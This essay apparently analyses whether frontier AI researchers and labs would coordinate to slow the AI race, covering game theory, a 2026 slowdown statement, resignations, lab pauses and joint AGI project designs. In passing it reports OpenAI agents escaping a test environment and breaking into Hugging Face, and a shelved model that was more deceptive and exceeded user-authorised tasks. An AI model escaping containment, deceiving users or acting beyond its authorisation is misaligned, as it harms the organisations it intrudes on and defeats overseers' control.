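A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability that B slows down, and treat the ranks as amounts of value. Slowing down is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), so slowing down is better if *p* is above one half. The two labs will both slow down if they trust each other to do so. Otherwise they will both race, even though both would rather slow down together.

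Trust gets harder with more players. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four slow down is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one racer is enough to spoil the result, A should race even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

Conditional restraint means slowing down only if others do, as a player in an assurance game would. Someone who wants to stop outright would slow down even if everybody else raced, while someone who wants AI soon for its own sake would prefer a race to a joint slowdown, however well inspectors enforced it.

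The statement can't be used to tell most of these people apart. In both games, both labs prefer a joint slowdown to a race, so a player in either game has a reason to ask for a slowdown. So does someone who wants to stop outright. Only someone who prefers the race has a clear reason to refuse.

The comments that 70 signatories left are more informative, although these signatories made up only 6% of the first day's list. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs saw that the others also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help create this common knowledge. All three seem to describe an assurance game, in which people mainly need to learn what the others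 want.

Other signatories were less trusting. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and thought any slowdown would have to be enforceable. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily but that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. If Zhao is right, American labs could be in an assurance game with each other but a prisoner's dilemma with Chinese labs, and the same researcher might trust a promise from Anthropic but demand inspections of a Chinese lab.

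A company and its employees can also have different incentives. Shareholders may gain most if their company races while the others wait. For a researcher who fears the technology, the benefits of winning may not make up for the danger, although equity gives the researcher some share of the gains.

### What researchers gave up

Signing the statement carried little risk, since well-known executives had signed too and anyone who was nervous could stay anonymous, as 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) did. In February, Google and OpenAI employees had published a letter urging their leaders to refuse to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. About half of its more than 450 signatories were anonymous, Engadget reported. The difference suggests that staff felt safer supporting a slowdown than challenging a possible government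 contract, but it might also reflect differences between employers, since the February signatories came overwhelmingly from Google.

A public essay takes more commitment, because readers can compare it with what the writer does next. In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared safety standards.

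In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that he was not saying that greatly accelerating this research was the right collective choice. His position closely fits conditional restraint, in that he pursues the work because the field is heading that way but would prefer the field to move more slowly.

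Pachocki also has reasons other than rivalry. He considers the need for defences against other people's AI the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, and he also expects new therapies and material abundance. He thinks OpenAI could concentrate on improving its models' mathematics research, but it has chosen not to because he feels that automated research on AI and alignment is more urgent. A chief scientist driven mainly by curiosity might have chosen differently. But Pachocki's essay didn't reduce his pay or disrupt his research programme, so it can't show how much he would sacrifice for a slower race.

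Jacob Coxon gave up much more. He had worked on pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he signed the July statement under his own name. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he resigned on 8 September, writing that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. The company was about to go public, so even a first instalment could have been worth a great deal.

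Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he cared about something more than the money. He also went beyond conditional restraint, because he stopped even though his rivals and colleagues had not. He asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the moment to call for different conditions (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He was urging them to treat the inevitability belief as something they could change by acting together.

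Some colleagues agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But he also believed Anthropic was trying its best. Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he planned to keep building, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

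The hundreds of signatories who kept their jobs may have been waiting for others to stop, consistent with conditional restraint. They may also have liked their work or wanted their shares to vest. Any of these motives would be a reason to stay, so we can't tell from their staying which ones they had.

### A more demanding promise

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on a discussion forum, suggests that researchers pledge to stop capabilities work for a set number of months if a minimum number of people at every frontier lab make the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would keep names secret until enough people had joined, and publish only the running totals.

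Suppose 300 researchers at each lab would stop work if 299 of their colleagues and 300 people at each rival did the same. Without a pledge, each sees the others working and carries on. A pledge that became binding only once 300 people at each lab had signed would let them all commit without the risk of stopping alone.

The pledge would also reveal more about researchers' motives than the July statement did. Organisers could ask each researcher how many colleagues, and which labs, would have to join before they would stop. Someone who would stop even if only American labs joined has a different view of the race from someone who would insist on DeepSeek and Alibaba. A researcher who would refuse even if every lab in the world joined probably has a reason to continue that doesn't depend on rivals.

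Even then, some researchers might refuse for reasons other than a preference for racing. They could lose their jobs for walking out, and those in the United States on certain work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job. The proposal also does not solve the problem of how organisers would confirm where people worked without exposing them to their employers.

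One commenter objected that labs a few months behind the leaders would catch up during a long stoppage unless their staff joined too. The commenter also worried that progress might depend more on computers and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The proposal's author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but that researchers might be losing this power.

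### What the companies did

The July signatories wrote that companies were under pressure not to slow down alone, and former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied that the labs' leaders could "just stop". OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work that year, OpenAI first. Altman said OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was a response to an emergency, so it shows only that OpenAI would stop temporarily after something had gone badly wrong.

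In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, who had signed the July statement, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

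Shelving a finished model is expensive, but customers dislike a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had fixed or replaced the product and kept competing.

Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, is better evidence of restraint. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A lab in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never slow down while its rivals kept going, because that is its worst outcome.

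One explanation is that Anthropic prefers to slow down if its rivals do too (an assurance game) and hoped they would follow. Another is that the delay was too short for it to lose the lead. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The company may also have wanted better security for its own sake, because thieves could sell or copy a stolen model.

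Firms made these decisions, so they are better evidence of the motives of the people in charge than of the staff's. Anthropic's six-week pause applied to its researchers whether they were eager to start the next training run or wanted to pause for a year. Employees may have influenced the decisions indirectly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that several chief executives began calling for a slowdown soon after Coxon resigned. But in June Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause, and Pachocki published his essay two days before Coxon left, so the resignation can't have started the change.

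OpenAI publicly endorsed an effort to build tools for pacing AI, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states. A verifiable slowdown would need outside inspection, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, names third-party auditors in his essay as one way of enforcing safety standards. If Bores is right, OpenAI opposed something its chief scientist wanted, and its lobbying would be a poor guide to what its researchers want.

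### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

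The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

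All three had signed the July statement under their own names, and Wang had commented that a race to automate AI research might go much faster than was ideal for safety. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dismissed them for signing. More than 300 of their colleagues had also signed, including the company's chief scientist, and OpenAI itself had endorsed the statement.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. Either way, the dismissals give other staff a reason to be careful. If OpenAI is right, three experienced researchers misjudged or ignored the rules on talking to outsiders, and a colleague might fear making a similar mistake. If the researchers are right, people can lose their jobs for disagreeing about safety.

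Such fears would make public statements a less reliable guide to opinion inside the company. They can't explain who signed in July, because the dismissals came more than two months later. But if OpenAI employees are slower to sign the next petition, the reason might be caution about their jobs as much as a change of mind about the race.

### What this means for the better-us argument

People who sincerely believe it is better for them to be at the frontier than for less careful groups to be there should support a slowdown that works on everyone, since it would hold those groups back too. Amodei and hundreds of his employees acted consistently with that belief when they signed. So did Pachocki, who recalled that OpenAI had sought far more computing power because it wanted to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI.

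Critics suspect that leading labs ask for rules to keep smaller competitors out. This suspicion applies mainly to executives and large shareholders, because a junior researcher gains little from another barrier to entry. But a rule that kept the leading labs ahead could also protect their employees' equity, so some employees who signed may have had a financial motive too.

Coxon's resignation challenges a different part of the argument, the claim that Anthropic is careful enough to justify taking part. He had seen two labs from the inside and thought neither was acting responsibly. Hubinger also knew the company well, but he stayed. Their disagreement suggests that knowing a lab well doesn't settle whether it is safe enough to be worth joining, though they had seen different work and had different jobs to give up.

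Anthropic could spare six weeks, but it is unclear whether it could spare a year. Nobody has observed a leading lab give up its lead for safety, and if one did, its rivals might follow or overtake it.

Nobody knows how many of the signatories would slow down if everybody else did, because that has never happened. For now, researchers who made that promise can work at full speed without breaking it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. According to TechRadar, China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic".

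## Which motives a joint project would leave in place

Many lab employees who want a slower pace say they can't slow down alone, because their rivals would carry on. A joint project would remove some or all of those rivals, but the other reasons for pushing capabilities might remain. No country has merged its frontier labs, so the best available evidence comes from the ownership and membership terms in published proposals and from surveys of which institutions AI researchers trust.

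### Three designs

A national merger would combine the labs of one country, or of one country and its allies, and leave rivals abroad. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would run a pilot project, increase investment gradually and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries come last, so foreign rivals would probably remain for most of the process. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also allows for rivals, and recommends a special division to track adversaries' progress and plan for one of them developing AGI.

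An international project would have no serious outside competitor only if it included every country able to train frontier models or persuaded those outside it to stop. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), people who design such projects have often taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the closest model. Forethought suggests Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, because it expects AGI's main uses to be commercial, though its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not call Intelsat the better model.

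The most detailed plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. China could join later, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. If China refused both to join and to stop, the result would be closer to a national merger with more members.

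A joint project could also keep competing teams inside it. Forethought's plan would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If it hired all three, they might keep their own staff, methods and rivalries. Teams could compete inside a national merger too, but the table assumes there is no serious outside rival in this case, to isolate the effect of internal competition.

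| Motive | National merger, rivals abroad | International project, no serious outsider | Competing teams inside one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Recognition | Survives, with foreign rivals to beat | Survives as a wish for rank among colleagues | Survives, with other teams to beat |
| Money | Rewards speed if pay follows valuation | Rewards speed if pay follows valuation | Rewards speed if pay follows valuation or the next contract |
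| Belief in great benefits | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Better-us argument | Survives, aimed at a foreign rival | Loses its force as a reason to hurry | Weak, but could return between teams |

### A foreign rival and the better-us argument

A national merger would change the rival in the "better us than them" argument. A researcher who once thought Anthropic should build AGI before OpenAI could instead think America should build it before China. Some people would find the new version more convincing, because they fear an authoritarian government more than a careless company.

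The merger might still give its staff more time, because a country's lead over foreign rivals can be longer than one lab's lead over domestic ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American lab will build AGI in 20 months, its nearest American competitor in 22 and the best Chinese lab in 26. The leading lab can spend up to two months on extra safety work before an American competitor overtakes it. The table shows how long the merged project could wait.

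| What happens after the American merger | United States finishes | China finishes | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country's speed changes | 20 months | 26 months | 6 months |
| Pooled chips make the American project 25% faster | 16 months | 26 months | 10 months |
| China merges its labs too, and both become 25% faster | 16 months | 20.8 months | 4.8 months |
| China becomes 25% faster, but bureaucracy cancels the American gain | 20 months | 20.8 months | 0.8 months |

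In the last row, the merged project has less time to spare than the leading lab had on its own. Forethought thinks pooled computing power could speed the United States up, bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas could slow it down, and China could respond with a merger of its own. It can't say which of these effects would be largest.

Even with a long lead, a joint project might not pause. Forethought points out that if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders could find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time. Staff might feel the same pressure, since people who had moved to a government site and accepted strict security to win a race would need a good explanation for a pause.

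### When no serious outsider remains

If nobody outside the joint project could build AGI, hurrying would not make the project more likely to be first. Being safer than its rivals would also stop mattering, because it would have no rivals to displace. An employee could still think it better to hold a job in the project than to leave that job to someone more careless. That is a reason to join, and perhaps to stay and argue, but not a reason to want the next model sooner.

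The argument loses its force only if researchers believe the outsiders have stopped. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would require members to get permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training, and to accept checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project that followed the same limit would receive part of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

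A fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years, well below the limit. The draft lets the project change the limit for this reason. But a researcher who suspected a secret programme abroad, or thought the limit was out of date, could still argue, despite the treaty, that it was better for their own side to build the technology than for others to do so.

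An international project might also speed AI up at first. Forethought wants it to fund training runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. It expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. This is meant to put the project far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stage, and Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. A researcher who joined because they wanted a slower pace might therefore spend the first years helping to speed AI up.

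### Pay that follows valuation

Any of the three designs could reward speed through pay. Forethought's plan would preserve much of the present incentive because member governments would invest and receive returns, and companies and individuals could buy non-voting shares. If Anthropic or OpenAI did the work under contract, their employees would presumably also keep their shares.

A monopoly would at least reduce how much shareholders lose by waiting. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $10 million today if AGI arrives on schedule, and the employee discounts future money by 10% a year. With no rivals, a year's delay would reduce their value to about $9.1 million. If a rival could use that year to take half the market, it would fall to about $4.5 million. The merger would cut the employee's loss from about $5.5 million to $0.9 million, which would still give them a reason to oppose the delay.

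To end this incentive, a project would have to buy out the old shares at a fixed price and pay its staff amounts that don't depend on the project's value. At Anthropic's listing price, a full buyout of its employees' options and stock units would have cost up to $232.5 billion. That is less than a quarter of what Forethought expects a single training run to cost by 2030, so governments willing to pay for the project could probably afford the buyout too. But the buyout would make employees rich, and the governments would then have to persuade them to keep working for a salary.

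If a joint project paid a bonus for each new capability, its staff would want to move fast even if they owned no shares. The project could instead pay for serious flaws found before release, though researchers might then report trivial flaws as serious ones.

A fixed salary would also do little to reassure people who fear the "permanent underclass". Forethought's plan would reserve 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally between them and half by population. Young researchers might worry less about owning a stake themselves if governments passed the profits on to their citizens, but the plan doesn't require governments to do so.

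### Curiosity, recognition and competing teams

The research would be at least as interesting after the labs merged. If the project had the world's largest computers, curious researchers might find it more attractive than any current lab. They would also have few alternatives, because frontier training would be banned elsewhere. Strict secrecy would bother some, but many have already accepted secrecy at their current employers.

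Researchers who want to be first need a rival. In a national merger, staff could still want to beat China. Without a serious outside rival, they could compete with one another, for instance to solve a hard problem first or to get their method into the main model. Secrecy might intensify this rivalry, because people who can't publish have only their colleagues to impress. Forethought expects that teams within a single Western project might still race, so a merger would reduce racing by less than the drop in the number of labs suggests.

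A project with several contractors would set up such a race on purpose, and could benefit from it. At CERN, separate teams used the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to search for the Higgs boson, and each team's result served as a check on the other's. Forethought similarly argues that competing AI companies have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. A project with only one team would avoid the haste of a race but lose these benefits.

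The better-us argument could also return within a joint project. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all teams in it, each might think it should get the next allocation of chips because the other two were less careful. Unlike today, though, the project's leaders could inspect all three and choose what to reward. The teams would race much as they do now if the chips went to the one whose model scored highest, but the same ambition would lead to more safety research if the chips went to the team that best understood its model's failures.

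Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could not easily threaten to replace a contractor, since choosing one takes two-thirds of the votes. The contractor might therefore feel free to ignore the safety instructions it was given, but it would also have less reason to rush its work to keep the contract.

### Trust in possible hosts

The staff of a joint project might have a different mix of motives from the staff of today's labs, because some researchers would refuse to join. AI graduates surveyed by CSET rated government jobs poorly on nearly everything except social impact. Two surveys from about the same time suggest that the host institution and the purpose of the work would both affect who joins.

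For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how much they trusted each of five organisations, drawn from a longer list, to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

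Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, with averages above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. In a 2018 survey, the American public had given the United Nations 1.06 and the US military 1.56. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73, less than half the public's score. A project under military control might therefore be easier to defend to American voters than to the researchers it needed to hire.

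Researchers can trust an organisation to act in the public interest without wanting to work for it. They might admire the United Nations, for example, but expect it to be a slow and frustrating employer. Opinions of particular institutions have probably also changed since 2019. OpenAI was then among the more trusted companies, but it had only just created its for-profit arm and was years away from releasing ChatGPT.

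The respondents also cared less about competition with China than the public did. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Reducing the risks of US-China competition came last among researchers, at 1.77, while the public gave it 2.52. Researchers with a first degree from China gave it 2.26, and those with one from Europe gave it 1.59. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have taken the risk seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. The answers also predate the present race, so they are weak evidence that a call to beat China would fail to recruit people now.

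Military uses provoked a much stronger reaction. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

Far fewer would probably resign in practice. The 31% includes people who would only threaten to leave, and respondents risk nothing by saying so in a survey. When Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018, but only a few of them resigned (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). Google decided not to renew the contract, so most of the signatories never had to decide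 whether to leave over it.

### Willingness to work for the Pentagon

Aiken, who also worked on CSET's survey of graduates, co-wrote a study of employees at American AI companies, a group somewhat closer to frontier lab staff. The researchers wrote to about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, or 4%. They found the employees less hostile to the military than the petitions suggested. Thirty-eight per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

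When Aiken and colleagues gave respondents a list of benefits, they selected interesting problems most often. When respondents had to justify the work in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good and 40% mentioned research or funding opportunities. Jasmine Sun's interviews and the graduate survey differed in the same way, with curiosity more prominent in one and doing good in the other.

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of several descriptions of a hypothetical military contract. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers, 42% were willing. When the disaster relief was global and involved collaboration with allies, 81% were willing, which was not significantly different from the 86% for American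 relief. Few respondents chose collaboration with allies when asked what would make them more willing to work for the department.

These groups are tiny, but the result suggests that an international name may not be enough to attract researchers, who seemed to care more about what the project was for. An international project that sold scientific and medical services might appeal to people who would refuse to join a weapons programme, but it might lose them if it secretly developed weapons for its members.

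Among people who felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. A government that recruited by warning about China would therefore tend to hire people who already accepted the case for racing.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, as does a 2021 RAND Corporation survey of software engineers and other technical staff that CSET later compared with its own results. The letter that Google and OpenAI employees published in February 2026 suggests that objections to particular military uses have lasted, but it doesn't show how its signatories would respond to a civilian project.

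### Public control without a pause

A newer survey (AAAI, 2025) included more direct questions about AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in March 2025 with a report by a panel of 24 researchers. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people whose main affiliation was academic and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students.

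The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a survey in which 82% of respondents thought that AGI developed by private companies should be publicly controlled, and 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Seventy-seven per cent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

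If the same people answered the questions about control and a pause, at least 52% both wanted public control and opposed a pause (82 + 70 − 100). These researchers might welcome a joint project but object if it stopped work. But "publicly controlled" is vague, so some respondents may have wanted a government to own AGI, while others would have been satisfied with strict regulation. Someone could also oppose pausing research until safety mechanisms exist but support a slower pace or a short delay before a particular model.

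These percentages may be based on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. The survey also covered AI research as a whole and probably included few people who train frontier models.

### How recruitment could change the motives

A merger could make a workforce more eager for speed without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 lab researchers want faster progress and 600 don't. If a national project run by the military attracted 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, it would hire 240 people who want faster progress and 180 who don't. The first group would then make up 57% of the staff, up from 40% at the labs. A project advertised as a way to slow down safely could instead attract a larger share of the researchers who don't want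 faster progress.

Forethought expects an international project to recruit more widely than an American one. Researchers from other countries might be reluctant to help the United States become completely dominant, and some of the best American researchers might not want to work for their own government. Forethought adds that international backing could especially help recruit Americans if the president were unpopular among machine learning researchers. Other governments could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on a purely American project.

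People who refused to join a joint project might still work in AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a project with a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at the most dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research. Other companies could still do other kinds of advanced AI work and profit from it. A researcher who objected to the project could take an interesting, well-paid job at one of them, so the project would have to compete for talent.

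### Whether the remaining motives would mean haste

Curious, ambitious or hopeful researchers on a joint project would not have to hurry, because managers control a project's budget and schedule. If the managers moved half of the chips from capabilities experiments to safety research, capabilities would probably advance more slowly, even if most of the staff disliked the decision. The move would only delay a project without serious rivals, while a lab in a race might lose its lead.

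Many researchers driven by curiosity might not mind a joint project. It is hard to work out what a neural network has learned, or whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, and such problems offer the technical challenge that AI graduates told CSET they wanted. Someone who enjoys difficult puzzles could move from capabilities research to these problems, provided that colleagues respected the work and there were enough chips for it. Someone who specifically wants to find out what a larger model can do would be harder to satisfy.

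*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a project in which enthusiasts would have less control over the pace. A team separate from the people who manage risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and internal auditors would examine the project more closely than ordinary government oversight does. The project would also prepare for the discovery of an unacceptable risk. These arrangements would give a cautious manager evidence and a procedure for stopping, though a manager determined to continue could still dispute the estimates.

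Before building AGI, the project could also give people who believe in AI's benefits some of what they want. Forethought suggests that governments subsidise AI for forecasting, policy advice and education, while companies continue with uses such as cancer screening. The project could then delay the most dangerous systems. But Forethought concedes that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, and "AI that can automate AI research" would be hard to define. The largest hopes for medicine also depend on AI that can do a scientist's work, so someone who wanted an end to disease would probably find the offer inadequate.

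That person would have a strong case for pressing any project to go faster. Patients would still be dying, and nobody could object that a careless competitor might exploit the project's mistakes. The believer might even argue that moving quickly would be less dangerous with the race over and the best safety researchers in one place. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, slightly more researchers preferred faster progress than slower progress, even assuming that every project would change speed equally. If opinions inside a joint project were similar, its leaders would face pressure both to speed up and to slow down.

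Some of the project's leaders would still believe in advancing AI. Dario Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and a merger would address only the first objection. Governments that had spent a trillion dollars on a training run would want cures, growth or a return on their investment, and might blame the project's managers for every year without visible results. The managers could therefore still hurry to satisfy those governments, even without foreign competition.

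Even believers who do not want maximum speed could oppose a long delay. A scientist might accept six months of extra testing but resist five years, since each additional year would have to reduce the risk enough to justify the lives lost by waiting. With no rival to blame, researchers inside the project would probably disagree about how much safer another delay would make the next model. That might be a healthier argument than the present one, but they still could not settle it without much better estimates of the risk.

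A merger would also make it harder for researchers to act on any of their motives. Labs now compete for staff, so a researcher who thinks one company is too slow or too reckless can threaten to join another. If there were only one employer for frontier work, resigning would give either researcher much less influence. Forethought adds that fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Its best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because of the concentration of power, though it considers the question very uncertain.

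The pace would then depend heavily on who controlled the project. Under Forethought's international plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founding countries could block a release. The draft treaty also requires a two-thirds vote to agree on a policy for scaling up safely. Within that policy, an American government that wanted AGI soon could push the research forward even if most of the scientists preferred to wait.
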